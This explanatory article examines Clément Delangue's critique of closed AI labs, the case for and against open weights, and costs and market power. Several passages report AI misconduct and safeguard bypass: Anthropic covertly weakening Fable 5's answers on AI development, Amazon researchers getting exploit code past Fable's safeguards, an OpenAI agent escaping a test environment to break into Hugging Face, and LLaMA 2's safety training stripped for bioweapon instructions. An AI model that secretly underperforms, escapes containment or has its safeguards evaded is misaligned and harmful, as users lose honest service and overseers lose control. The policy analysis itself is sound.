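# Clément Delangue's critique of closed AI labs and concentration of power

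## Who is Clément Delangue, and why does he call concentration of power the biggest risk in AI?

Clément Delangue is a French entrepreneur who runs Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. Since 2023 he has argued, in interviews and before the US Congress, that the greatest risk in AI is that a few companies will control it. He started Hugging Face in New York in 2016 with Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, and their first product was a chatbot. Borthwick (2026), the company's first investor, recalls in *Hugging Face + Nvidia* that the founders wanted to build a general companion when most bots did one narrow job, such as reporting the weather. Then Google released BERT, an early language model, and in less than a week the team published a version that other developers could use in PyTorch, a common machine learning toolkit. They then turned the company into a place where anyone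 could publish and download models. By June 2023 users had shared more than 200,000 models there, 5,000 of them in a single week. In September 2026 Delangue agreed to sell the company to the chipmaker Nvidia.

Most of what Hugging Face's site offers is free, and the company earns its money from customers who pay for extras, such as private storage with access controls or rented computers to run models. *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing, and the Future* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) puts its annual recurring revenue above $100 million in July 2026. The business depends on a supply of models that people can download. A developer who uses OpenAI's models pays OpenAI and has little reason to pay Hugging Face, while every good open model gives Hugging Face more to store, run and charge for. Delangue has also made openness part of the brand. In 2023, he told Quartz, the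 company tried to make transparency its calling card. He therefore has a commercial interest in his warning, just as the labs he criticises have one in the opposite conclusion. That interest doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to ask whether the argument would hold if somebody else made it.

### What "open" means

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers. Customers use the model through an API, which sends requests from their software to those computers and returns the answers, usually for a fee per use. The developer can therefore log the requests, refuse some of them, close an account or change the model overnight.

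An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and usually modify. Users can fine-tune it (train it further on their own data for a particular task), and the original developer cannot see what they do with it. Open-source AI, in the strict sense, also includes what an outsider would need to study and rebuild the model, above all the training data and code. Delangue often uses "open source" for both. This is usually harmless, but the difference matters for his claims about transparency, because outsiders cannot learn from the weights alone what data a model was trained on. He partly acknowledged this when he told Congress that some safety work requires open datasets as well as open models.

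Openness also comes in degrees. Hugging Face lets a developer share a model with only a chosen group, such as researchers. Delangue told Turing Post that comparing open weights with a closed API is like comparing an engine with a car, because there are also tools, routing and sometimes several models behind the API. He meant this as a defence of open models that seem to lag. But the comparison also points to a drawback of open weights, since people who download them get none of the filters and monitoring that a lab builds around its model.

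### The warning from 2023 to 2026

The earliest version of this claim comes from Delangue's conversation with Amjad Masad, the head of the coding company Replit, almost certainly at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit in spring 2023, which was recorded in Newcomer's *Open-Source AI*. *The Openness of AI* (Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, 2023) quotes Delangue as saying, "Personally I think the main risk for AI today is concentration of power." His reason had more to do with knowledge than money. He said companies were building these systems behind closed doors, so the public heard that "glorified auto-completes" were about to destroy the world. Talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, focused attention on "something that hasn't happened, and might never happen", while people neglected bias, misinformation and control of power.

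By June, Delangue was calling concentration of power the "biggest" risk rather than the "main" one. Perrigo (2023), in *Hugging Face*, quoted him on 21 June warning of "power and understanding controlled and concentrated in the hands of a few". The next day he testified to the House science committee. His opening statement, recorded in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), was milder and did not rank risks. He told the members that open science and open source spread economic gains to hundreds of thousands of small companies and give civil society, academia and policymakers the means to "counterbalance the power of big private companies". He was sharper in the paper he submitted, *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), where he wrote that a few organisations with large resources dominate the field and give outsiders little or no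 access to their newest systems. He urged Congress to help many people widen the range of useful applications, not merely let a select few improve the most capable models.

The fullest statement appeared the same year in an interview for TIME's list of influential people in AI. Its wording is so close to the June quotation that both probably come from one conversation. On 13 September 2023, Delangue joined the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia at the first AI Insight Forum, Senator Chuck Schumer's closed-door meeting on AI regulation. Each participant had three minutes, according to Fortune (2023). Search Engine Journal summarised Delangue's prepared statement as a plea for openness and coordination across sectors, with a caution about misinformation and ethical concerns, and did not mention concentration of power.

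Delangue returned to the theme in 2026. Borthwick quotes him as telling the Financial Times that open models help in fighting "concentration of power which is, in my opinion, the biggest risk in AI". In a post on 9 June 2026, he said he feared the concentration of "power, capabilities and economic wealth".

Delangue's main claim has barely changed in three years: he still ranks the concentration of too much in too few organizations above AI's other risks. In 2023 he warned about concentrated power and understanding, and proposed transparency as the remedy. In 2026 he still named power, but replaced understanding with capabilities and wealth. He had already talked to Congress about economic gains, but there he presented them as a benefit of openness. Now he treats their absence as part of the threat.

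These statements combine an economic warning with a political one. The economic warning is about who profits. Shahin Farshchi of Lux Capital, an investor in Hugging Face, made it most plainly at the House hearing, where he said that the most advanced models cost more than $100 million to train and that he feared a repeat of Standard Oil. Delangue makes the same case in POLITICO Tech's *The Hugging Face case for open AI*, where he defends open models as necessary to stop big technology companies from gaining more market power. The political warning is about who decides how AI behaves and who is in a position to object. Either problem can exist without the other. Five closed labs in fierce competition might drive prices down but still leave regulators without the information they need. A single company with government inspectors on site could be accountable to the public and still keep all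 the profit. Delangue proposes open models as the solution to both problems and seldom says which one he is addressing.

### The argument he gave TIME

The TIME interviewer raised the argument that spreading advanced AI widely is dangerous, and that the dangers are easier to control with fewer big players. Delangue replied that companies may have good intentions, but they are "private profit-seeking organizations by nature", and their founders did not design them to serve the public good. He said outsiders must therefore hold them in check, but regulators, who have that job, cannot regulate what they do not understand and cannot see into. In his view, wider access spreads understanding to people outside the companies, who become "counterpowers", and gives regulators the knowledge they lack. He concluded that more democratisation brings fewer risks.

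The premise about motive also applies to Hugging Face, a for-profit company. This is consistent with the argument, which is that nobody, including Delangue, should hold this power unchecked.

Delangue's premise about regulators is the strongest part of his argument, but it doesn't fully support his conclusion. Regulators need to be able to examine AI systems, and a law can give them that access without anyone publishing weights. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI auditor who testified alongside Delangue at the House hearing, asked for this kind of access for independent researchers, and pointed out that Google DeepMind and OpenAI were to open their models to the British government. Delangue himself recommended thorough documentation for every AI system, whether open or closed. He also cited a Stanford study that scored developers against the European Union's draft AI Act. BigScience, an open project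 that Hugging Face had led, was the only one to score above 75%, while Anthropic and several others scored under 25%. This is decent evidence that open developers disclosed more in 2023, when disclosure was largely voluntary, but it doesn't show that regulators can learn what they need only from open models.

Delangue's argument that access creates "counterpowers" has a different weakness. Anyone can download an open model, and not everyone who does will use it to hold a company to account. He conceded in the written testimony that a fully open system "can attract malicious actors". To show that more counterpowers mean fewer risks, he would have to estimate how much harm those actors will do, and he did not give TIME an estimate.

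### Is it the biggest risk?

People in this debate disagree about whether concentration of power is the biggest risk in AI, but hardly any of them deny that it is a danger. Dario Amodei, who runs the closed lab Anthropic, has said that he is uncomfortable with it too, as Angelo (2026) reported in Fortune.

Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, proposed several controls to the House committee. Companies would report any training run above 10^26 operations (a measure of the computing used to train a model), cloud providers would check the identity of customers who train large models, and developers would have to protect their models against theft. These measures all target a small number of large, identifiable firms. They become much less effective once a model's weights are public, because people can then run or alter the model without a giant cluster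 or an account with the developer.

Matheny also told the committee that nobody could take back a model once it was published, so he wanted testers to probe the largest models for dangerous abilities first. A developer who finds a flaw in a closed model can fix it for every customer at once, but with a published model the developer can only post a better version and hope people switch to it. Two weeks before the hearing, senators had written to Mark Zuckerberg about the leaked weights of LLaMA, a language model from Meta. VentureBeat quotes their fear that people would use it for spam, fraud and malware.

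Shortly after Matheny's remark, Delangue responded to the question of how to keep open source safe by saying that secrecy slows the United States down more than it slows China. That may be true, but it concerns competition and does not address the problem of recalling a released model. Earlier he had proposed that Congress regulate AI as it does software, by its final uses in risky fields. Matheny had already objected that, with the largest models, nobody may know enough in advance to list the uses. Much of the disagreement about open weights is over whether the dangerous uses are few and foreseeable. If they are, policing them is enough; otherwise, the last chance to act is before release.

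At the Senate forum, for example, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology said that his team had needed only $800 and a few hours to strip the safety controls from LLaMA 2, after which the model gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find the same information on the internet, according to the Press Herald. Harris's test indicates that a developer cannot count on safety training to survive in weights that others control. Zuckerberg's reply concerns a different question, whether the result makes anybody more dangerous. That depends on how much the model adds to an ordinary search, which neither man had measured.

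Cyberattacks raise the same question. Matheny told the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology that people could use models that write computer code to make cyber weapons, perhaps one day cheaply and on a scale beyond what even state programmes could manage at the time. An attacker could run an open model or misuse a closed one through an ordinary account, so keeping weights private would not keep attackers away from AI. But a lab can close an account once it notices the abuse, which is impossible with a downloaded copy. How much danger open weights add depends on how often the labs would notice in time and how far the best open models lag behind the closed ones.

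Delangue answers the misuse objection by arguing that wide access also equips defenders. In his written testimony he pointed to research on watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in a model's text so that software can later recognise it. A University of Maryland team developed one well-known method on OPT, an open model from Meta. In a newer example, Borthwick writes that engineers at Delangue's own company turned to open tools during a break-in in July 2026 because the guardrails on closed models got in their way. Both cases show that defenders sometimes need a model they control, but not that defenders gain more than attackers do. The open weights that researchers needed to study watermarking also let anyone who runs them on their own machine switch the watermark off. Matheny, too, expected AI to strengthen cyber defence, but he treated a lasting advantage for defenders as something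 that research had yet to secure.

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, has replied to Delangue that extinction is a larger risk than concentration of power. It is hard to dispute that extinction would be more severe, since it is permanent, while people can in principle win power back from a company. But opinions differ widely on how likely it is. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) describes a later forum, without Delangue, at which Schumer asked seventeen participants for their probability of doom from AGI. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, said afterwards that the odds of a coin flip, two heads in a row and Russian roulette were all unacceptable. Hodan Omaar, a technology policy analyst, put the risk near that of other unproven catastrophes, such as physicists creating a black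 hole in a particle accelerator. The computer scientist Stuart Russell noticed that the people who answered "zero" were almost exactly those with a financial interest.

Delangue's remark that AGI "might never happen" is too weak to settle this dispute in his favor. Bourgon could accept it, since an event with a one-in-four chance might never happen either. To put concentration first, Delangue would have to argue that the chance of extinction is tiny, or that concentration is far worse than it looks. The second argument could draw on an interview with 80,000 Hours in which Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a future where voters grow rich and content while a handful of people effectively make the political decisions that matter. If such an arrangement became permanent, the gap in severity between concentration and extinction would narrow considerably. But that scenario requires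 very capable AI, and in 2023 Delangue described language models as glorified auto-completes.

Delangue doesn't compare the likelihood and severity of concentration with those of misuse or extinction in any of these statements. He comes nearest in the written testimony, where he says that closed systems can hide illegal or harmful data from auditors and that open ones can attract bad actors. He then recommends documentation, restricted access for sensitive models, and moderation, which is sensible advice for someone running a platform but doesn't rank the risks. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) makes the case more carefully. Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and sees why centralised access appeals to people who fear them. He objects that a handful of private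 companies then decide who may work at the frontier and what the rest of society gets to see. He asks only that governments count concentration as a risk in its own right when they choose a safety policy, which doesn't require him to show that it is the biggest.

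## What does he hold against OpenAI and the other closed labs?

OpenAI is a good test of Delangue's warning because its founders started close to his position. In December 2015 they announced a non-profit laboratory that would encourage its researchers to publish papers and code and would share any patents with the world. But in January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote privately to his co-founder Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building advanced AI. Sutskever said the "open" in the name meant that everybody should benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk.

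### How OpenAI closed, and partly reopened

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published larger versions in stages and the complete weights in November, nine months after the announcement. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

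In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 through a paid API and did not release the weights. The company said that the income would help pay for its research, that few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and that it could cut off API customers who misused the model but could not take back weights once people had downloaded them. With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI also stopped describing its work in detail. The technical report left out the model's size, the computing power behind it, the training data and the method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models".

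Delangue made his remark about systems built behind closed doors that spring. Later in 2023 he told TIME that open science and open source were "the basis of what AI has been built on", and that everyone had been building "very collaboratively". He was right about the history. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind every GPT model, and OpenAI was free to use it. If labs draw on shared research and then stop adding to it, outsiders can fairly feel cheated. But a lab could acknowledge that it relied on open research and still think it unwise to publish instructions for building a dangerous model.

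In August 2025 OpenAI partly reversed course and released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that allows commercial use. Before the release, its staff fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that it still fell below the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI did not release the training data, and two days later it launched a stronger, closed model, GPT-5. Delangue has also spoken warmly of the company, describing their relationship in August 2026 as a "healthy collaboration" and saying OpenAI had been "good partners", according to Quartz.

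OpenAI's safety reasons and commercial reasons are hard to separate because they usually support the same decision. With GPT-2, the safety reason was probably sincere, since the company had no product to protect and released the model once its fears had eased. Its silence about GPT-4 is harder to justify on safety grounds. Knowing a model's size helps people build a similar model rather than write spam, and those people are competitors, whether or not they are also careless. The secrecy also left regulators uninformed, which was Delangue's main argument to TIME.

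### Who may use the strongest models

Besides criticizing what the closed labs publish, Delangue objects that a few companies decide who may use advanced AI and for what. The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the clearest example so far.

On 9 June Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could pay to use Claude Fable 5. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, in collaboration with the US government. Separate AI systems screened requests to Fable. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or suspected distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), they passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic reasoned that an answer that helps a security engineer may help an attacker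 just as much. It admitted that the filters were stricter than ideal and would catch harmless requests, but expected them to act in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Anthropic also restricted Fable's help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Fable would answer these requests with reduced ability and give no sign of it. Latent Space's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5* reproduces the original passage, in which the company listed its methods: altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and applying a light form of fine-tuning. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic. In its *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, the company explained that it was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without equal safeguards, though it was unsure how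 severe this danger was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude.

Researchers found the passage within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. The frontier would still advance, he argued, and the imbalance of power would grow. Anthropic apologised for "the wrong tradeoff" and made the restriction visible, but kept it in place. Under the revised system card of 11 June, requests covered by the restriction go to an Opus model, as requests about hacking do.

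Delangue's 9 June post about concentration of power seems to belong to this dispute. Latent Space listed it among reactions from people who accused the labs of pulling up the ladder behind them, and AINews (2026) named him the next day among the critics of the hidden limits. But the newsletters made this connection, and the sentence Latent Space quotes does not mention Anthropic. Delangue has also complained about "doom marketing", in which a lab advertises a model's power by stressing how dangerous it is.

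Some critics objected only to the secrecy. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from the open-models newsletter Interconnects, accepts that Anthropic was within its power to filter questions about hacking and biology openly, and calls this consistent with the company's views. A user who sees a refusal can take the question elsewhere, but one who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may blame their own idea, which is a serious problem in research. Delangue's objection is broader, because the company still decides what to refuse even when the refusal is visible.

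Howard's objection is the hardest for Anthropic to answer. The filters on hacking and biology protect the public from attackers, but the limit on AI development protects the public only if Anthropic is a safer developer than the people it holds back. Anthropic itself makes that judgment. It may be right, but outsiders have little way to check.

Some remedies would not require labs to publish their weights. Konwinski compares AI to railways, telecommunications and electricity, which changed who could take part in the economy and who gained from it. Governments required many such monopolies to serve all customers on published terms. A similar duty could stop a lab from turning away a competitor without good reason, while still letting it block an attacker.

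### When the government closed the door

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

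The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

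For nearly three weeks, a paying customer in Paris or Nairobi lost access to the model because of a letter they had no part in and could not appeal. Anthropic was also a victim. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it agreed that the state should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law, and it did not think this was one. The episode supports Delangue's view that closed models let very few people control access. It also suggests that he may be leaving out governments, which can easily control a model that runs on one company's computers.

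One of the models that reproduced the Amazon result was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. No order from Washington could have withdrawn the copies that people had already downloaded. Whether this is a flaw depends on what the government has found. It is reassuring to anyone who fears an arbitrary shutdown, but it would be a serious problem if the next discovery were a real danger rather than routine defensive work, which is how Anthropic describes this one.

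### The July break-in

A month later, Delangue's own company ran into the limits of closed models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems through a malicious dataset. The agent reached some internal data and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models. Hugging Face did not know at the time whose agent it was. OpenAI later acknowledged that its technology had escaped from a test environment.

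The attacker left a log of more than 17,000 events, and Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help them read it. They first tried frontier models through commercial APIs, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials and the attacker's data inside the company. Fortune (2026) reported that the choice of a Chinese model drew even more attention than the attack.

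Hugging Face concluded from this that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, but added that the case was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Delangue went much further on television two weeks later. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), he says that concentrating everything behind closed doors in a few organisations "doesn't work", and that open models are the only way defenders can protect themselves. He also says the team used Nvidia's version of the Chinese model, whereas the disclosure names Z.ai's own release.

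It is true that a company that relies on an API can lose access when it most needs it, even if it has done nothing wrong. A lab could reduce the problem by vetting defenders in advance and lifting the filters for them, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. But the lab would still choose which defenders to admit, and a company that never applied would be no better off during an attack. The point about credentials is even stronger, because loosening the filters would not solve that problem. Anthropic had just begun to keep all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, so an investigator who sent one of them a log full of working passwords would have left a copy with a third party.

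One case doesn't show that open weights favour defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who can set up a very large model at short notice, and many victims do not. To find out, researchers would need to compare many incidents, including attacks that used open models.

Delangue also infers that withholding models doesn't work, because this attack came from systems that OpenAI had not released. Withholding a model does not prevent an accident inside the lab, but publishing it would not have prevented this one either, and would have let many more people run the same kind of experiment with less care. The obvious remedy is better containment at the lab. Delangue himself blamed engineers' mistakes, and compared the agents to a dishwasher that someone had loaded with the wrong product.

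His practical proposals fit the case better than his slogan. When the interviewer asked about a bill that would let Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous model, he called instead for mandatory disclosure of cyberattacks by AI agents. He also wanted access to the agents' traces, which record what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Neither proposal requires a lab to publish its weights.

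After the break-in, Delangue began to describe the danger as one of "asymmetry". He argued on CBS that the world is safer when attackers and defenders have similar capabilities. In *Clement Delangue*, a collection of interview transcripts, he extends the idea to the imbalance between a few companies and everyone else, and between a few countries and the rest of the world. But equal access may not make attackers and defenders equally strong. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close them all, so giving both the same model could favor either side.

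### Paying for the same training many times

Delangue also thinks secrecy is wasteful. In June 2025 he argued that American labs each pay for the same expensive training, while Chinese labs such as DeepSeek spread the cost by releasing their work, according to TBPN Digest's summary, *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on hitting 10M developers* (2025). He has put the gain from sharing at "an order of magnitude".

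A simple model shows what that figure would require. Suppose that *n* labs each spend an amount *C*, and that a fraction *d* of the work is the same at every lab. Working in secret, they spend *nC* in total. If they share, they pay for the common part once, which costs *dC*, and each still pays for its own part, which comes to *n*(1 − *d*)*C*. Sharing therefore cuts the total bill by a factor of

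*n* / (*n*(1 − *d*) + *d*).

| Number of labs | Half the work duplicated | 80% duplicated | 95% duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| No limit | 2 | 5 | 20 |

With five labs and 80% duplication, the saving is about 2.8-fold, which is a lot of money but well short of tenfold. The factor can't exceed the number of labs, so a tenfold saving needs at least ten labs, and exactly ten would have to duplicate everything. The factor also can't exceed 1/(1 − *d*), where *d* is the share of work duplicated, so more than 90% of the work has to be the same however many labs take part. Only a handful of companies train models at the frontier, and it is hard to believe that their work overlaps that much.

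The formula leaves out some benefits of sharing. It counts only the labs' own spending, so it omits the benefit to a university or start-up that could never have paid *C* but could build on the published result. It also covers only one round of training, and progress might compound over several rounds if every lab could start its next model from the best methods anyone had found. Delangue could defend a larger number for either reason, but he would then be claiming faster progress and wider use, which requires different evidence from a claim about duplicated spending.

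Other omissions also weaken Delangue's argument. Some duplication is useful, since two teams that solve a problem separately can expose each other's errors or find different solutions. The formula also holds *C* fixed, although a lab that expects to get its rivals' results for free has less reason to pay for its own. The saving also depends on what the labs share. If they shared only weights, other labs would still have to pay to work out how to train the next model, so an open-weight release such as gpt-oss achieves only part of what Delangue wants.

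### Does secrecy help China?

Delangue uses the same argument to warn that the United States is giving up its lead. Zuhair reports in *The U.S. Will Be ‘Cooked’ in the AI Industry* that when Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company, released a model with 560 billion parameters, Delangue urged American labs to share the science behind their models. On 3 August 2026 he told CNBC that Chinese developers were "clearly dominating on open models" while American ones were "building in silos". He said he wouldn't be surprised if China began to dominate at the frontier too by the end of that year or the next.

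Downloads from Delangue's own platform support the first half of this, since Chinese models had the largest share of any country. The forecast has less support. American labs still offer the strongest models with less than a month of 2026 left, so only the later date is still possible. Stan (2026) notes in *American models broke into Hugging Face* that the argument suits Delangue's business, but finds it hard to dismiss after the July break-in. But the break-in is weak evidence for it. GLM-5.2 was useful because it was available and would do the work, which doesn't show that Chinese labs are about to overtake American ones.

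The argument also has a gap, because American labs cannot publish their methods for one another without also publishing them for China. Delangue described the same effect in the other direction on CBS, where he praised open models because American companies can modify and run them wherever they come from. Openness would help the United States in the race only if American labs gained more from reading each other's work than Chinese labs gained from reading it. That is possible, since Chinese labs already share among themselves and have less duplicated work left to eliminate. But Anthropic acts on the opposite assumption, and limits distillation because it has found large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities into competing models in authoritarian countries.

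The labs also reply that they need income from their current models to pay for the next ones. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on subscriptions and API fees for that income, as Zuhair points out. If a rival could offer the same model a week later without having paid for the research, the price would fall towards the cost of running it, and investors would have little reason to fund another. Meituan can afford to give a model away because it makes its money from deliveries, but OpenAI has no such business to support it.

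This reply justifies a head start but not permanent secrecy. Latent Space cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by about four months on average. If that is roughly right, a lab earns its premium in the first months after a model's release and would lose much less by publishing its methods a year or two later. Delangue's case is strongest against labs that keep even their old models closed, because by then competitors have caught up and the labs have little need left to recover their research costs. Misuse may still be a danger, and a lab that wants to keep an old model closed would have to justify it on those grounds.

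## Would more organisations building AI spread power?

Delangue's alternative is for the companies, universities and individuals who now pay for closed models to adapt and run their own. If enough of them did, leading labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic would earn less and have power over fewer people, even if they published nothing.

### From renting to owning

On TechCrunch's Equity podcast in July 2026, Delangue said companies typically try an idea on a frontier lab's API, then switch to an open model when the product has real users and the bill has grown. He expects the labs to keep the most valuable work and remain large businesses, according to Recall's *Hugging Face's CEO on why companies are done renting their AI* (2026). He was more critical of them in *Fireside Chat with Datadog CEO Olivier Pomel and Hugging Face CEO* (2026), where he argued that a company that only uses an API has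 a supplier who will try to "milk you as much as possible" and may launch a rival to its product.

He also expects many specialised models to replace a few general ones. In an October 2024 interview, according to VoiceRank (2024), he predicted that thousands of companies would build models for their own uses. On the investment firm a16z's podcast in July 2026, Delangue and colleagues discussed how routing, in which software sends each request to whichever model suits it, could change who makes money in AI. Routing might do this, but whoever runs the router would then decide which models get used, much as a search engine's owner influences which shops get visitors.

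Most of this has not happened yet. The table lists what Delangue reported in 2026 alongside what he predicts, based on his conversations with Pomel, Turing Post and the 2024 interviewer.

| | What he reports | What he predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Where the work runs | 99% of workloads are calls to large proprietary models | Perhaps 5% of tokens go to a big proprietary API |
| Who builds | 15 million "AI builders" on Hugging Face | 50 million people, maybe 100 million "at some point" |
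| Which models they use | More and more small, specialised ones on his platform | Thousands of companies with models of their own |

Delangue gave the 99% figure in conversation, without a source. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) cites research that broadly supports it, with closed models taking 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Delangue is therefore predicting a reversal of the present market.

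Delangue has a good view of companies that make the switch, because many of them use Hugging Face. A company that is happy with Claude has no reason to appear there, so he can't use his platform's data to work out what share of customers leave. In its spring report on open models, Hugging Face (2026) said that over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had verified accounts, and by June Delangue put the figure at half. That is fast growth, but one research team can open an account while the rest of the company keeps using an API.

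### When owning pays

As an invented example, suppose a company that runs its own model pays $20,000 a month for engineers' time and reserved machines, regardless of use, plus $1 per million tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word). A closed API has no fixed cost and charges $5 per million. The company saves $4 on every million tokens it moves to its own model, so it needs to move 5 billion a month to recover the $20,000.

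As a middle way, a hosting company can run an open model for many customers at once and charge each by the token, say $2 per million.

| Tokens a month | Closed API | Own model | Open model from a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $500 | $20,100 | $200 |
| 1 billion | $5,000 | $21,000 | $2,000 |
| 5 billion | $25,000 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| 20 billion | $100,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 50 billion | $250,000 | $70,000 | $100,000 |

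At 5,000 tokens per customer conversation, 5 billion tokens a month covers a million conversations. A large bank might have that many. A clinic, a school, a local newspaper or a young start-up almost certainly doesn't, and these are the organisations Delangue most wants to free from the labs. On these numbers they would do best with a host, since owning is better only above 20 billion tokens a month. They would still be renting, but several hosts can offer the same open model, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may offer it.

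The break-even point is sensitive to the lab's price and the fixed cost. If the lab cut its price to $2, owning would be cheaper only above 20 billion tokens, and at $1 it would never be cheaper. If the fixed cost halved instead, the break-even point would fall to 2.5 billion. Delangue expects AI agents to reduce that fixed cost. He told Turing Post that his company's own agent, ML Intern, could now fine-tune small models, and that in half an hour it had aced the test Hugging Face gave to applicants for research jobs.

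A small model on a laptop has a fixed cost close to zero, because people usually have the hardware already. Delangue told Pomel that a Stanford study had found such a model could answer 71% of everyday assistant queries. So owning a model makes sense for a person with modest needs and for a company with enormous traffic. It is hardest to justify for an organisation that needs a strong model but doesn't use it much.

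Besides cost, Delangue's reasons for owning a model include privacy and protection from a supplier that raises prices or withdraws a model. Pomel, who agrees with him, pointed out that a better commercial model has often come out by the time a company has customised one. Delangue replied that companies once said they didn't need to write software, then learned to and saw the value. The comparison is fair for a technology company, but most organisations still buy nearly all their software.

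### Who counts as a builder?

Delangue's figures for the number of AI builders are inconsistent. He told Turing Post in May that the people with the skills to train and optimise models numbered "a few hundred thousand" or the low millions. In June he told Pomel that 15 million AI builders were using Hugging Face, and by the Equity interview his figure was 16 or 17 million. The spring report gave 13 million "users", so the larger numbers are probably registered accounts. An increase to 100 million builders would be less than sevenfold from 15 million, but fiftyfold from two million skilled people. The number of accounts will also become a worse measure of the number of people, since Delangue thinks agents may outnumber humans on the platform by the end of 2026.

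His better argument for more builders is that he hopes a wider group would work more on medicine, biology and climate, which he thinks interest Silicon Valley less than they should. That could happen even if the same few labs stayed at the frontier. It would spread influence over what AI is used for, which is worth having, but it wouldn't give a hundred million people any influence over what the strongest models can do or who gets them first.

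### What open models still depend on

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the main case against this hope in a 2023 paper, *Open (For Business)*, and published a later version in *Nature* in 2024. Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal, and West helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies. They accept that openness can let people inspect, reuse and extend a system, but argue that it does little by itself to change who holds power.

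They argue that building and deploying a large model takes powerful chips and data centres, huge amounts of data, people to clean and label that data, and software tools to make these work together. A few companies control most of this. Publishing a model's weights gives others that model, but those companies still control what is needed to build the next one. A start-up that fine-tunes an open model still buys computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and those clouds still buy most of their chips from Nvidia.

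Openness can also make the large companies stronger. When outsiders improve a company's free model or tool, the company can use their work in its own products. A free tool that becomes the standard also lets its maker influence how everyone else builds. One example is PyTorch, which came from Meta (then Facebook). Hugging Face's history fits this pattern, since the company took off by rewriting a Google model for PyTorch.

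Later evidence mostly supports them. AMD and Nvidia, which both sell chips, published more new open models in 2026 than anyone else in the United States, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the platform's August report. A free model is good advertising for the hardware that runs it. Alibaba gains in a similar way. It offers its open Qwen models through its own cloud service to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa, according to Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). More users lead to more adapted versions, which attract more users.

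### A way to leave

The best reply to Widder, Whittaker and West is that a company that downloads a model's weights can move them from one cloud to another and keep using the model. A customer of a closed lab can switch labs, but loses the model and any fine-tuning done on it.

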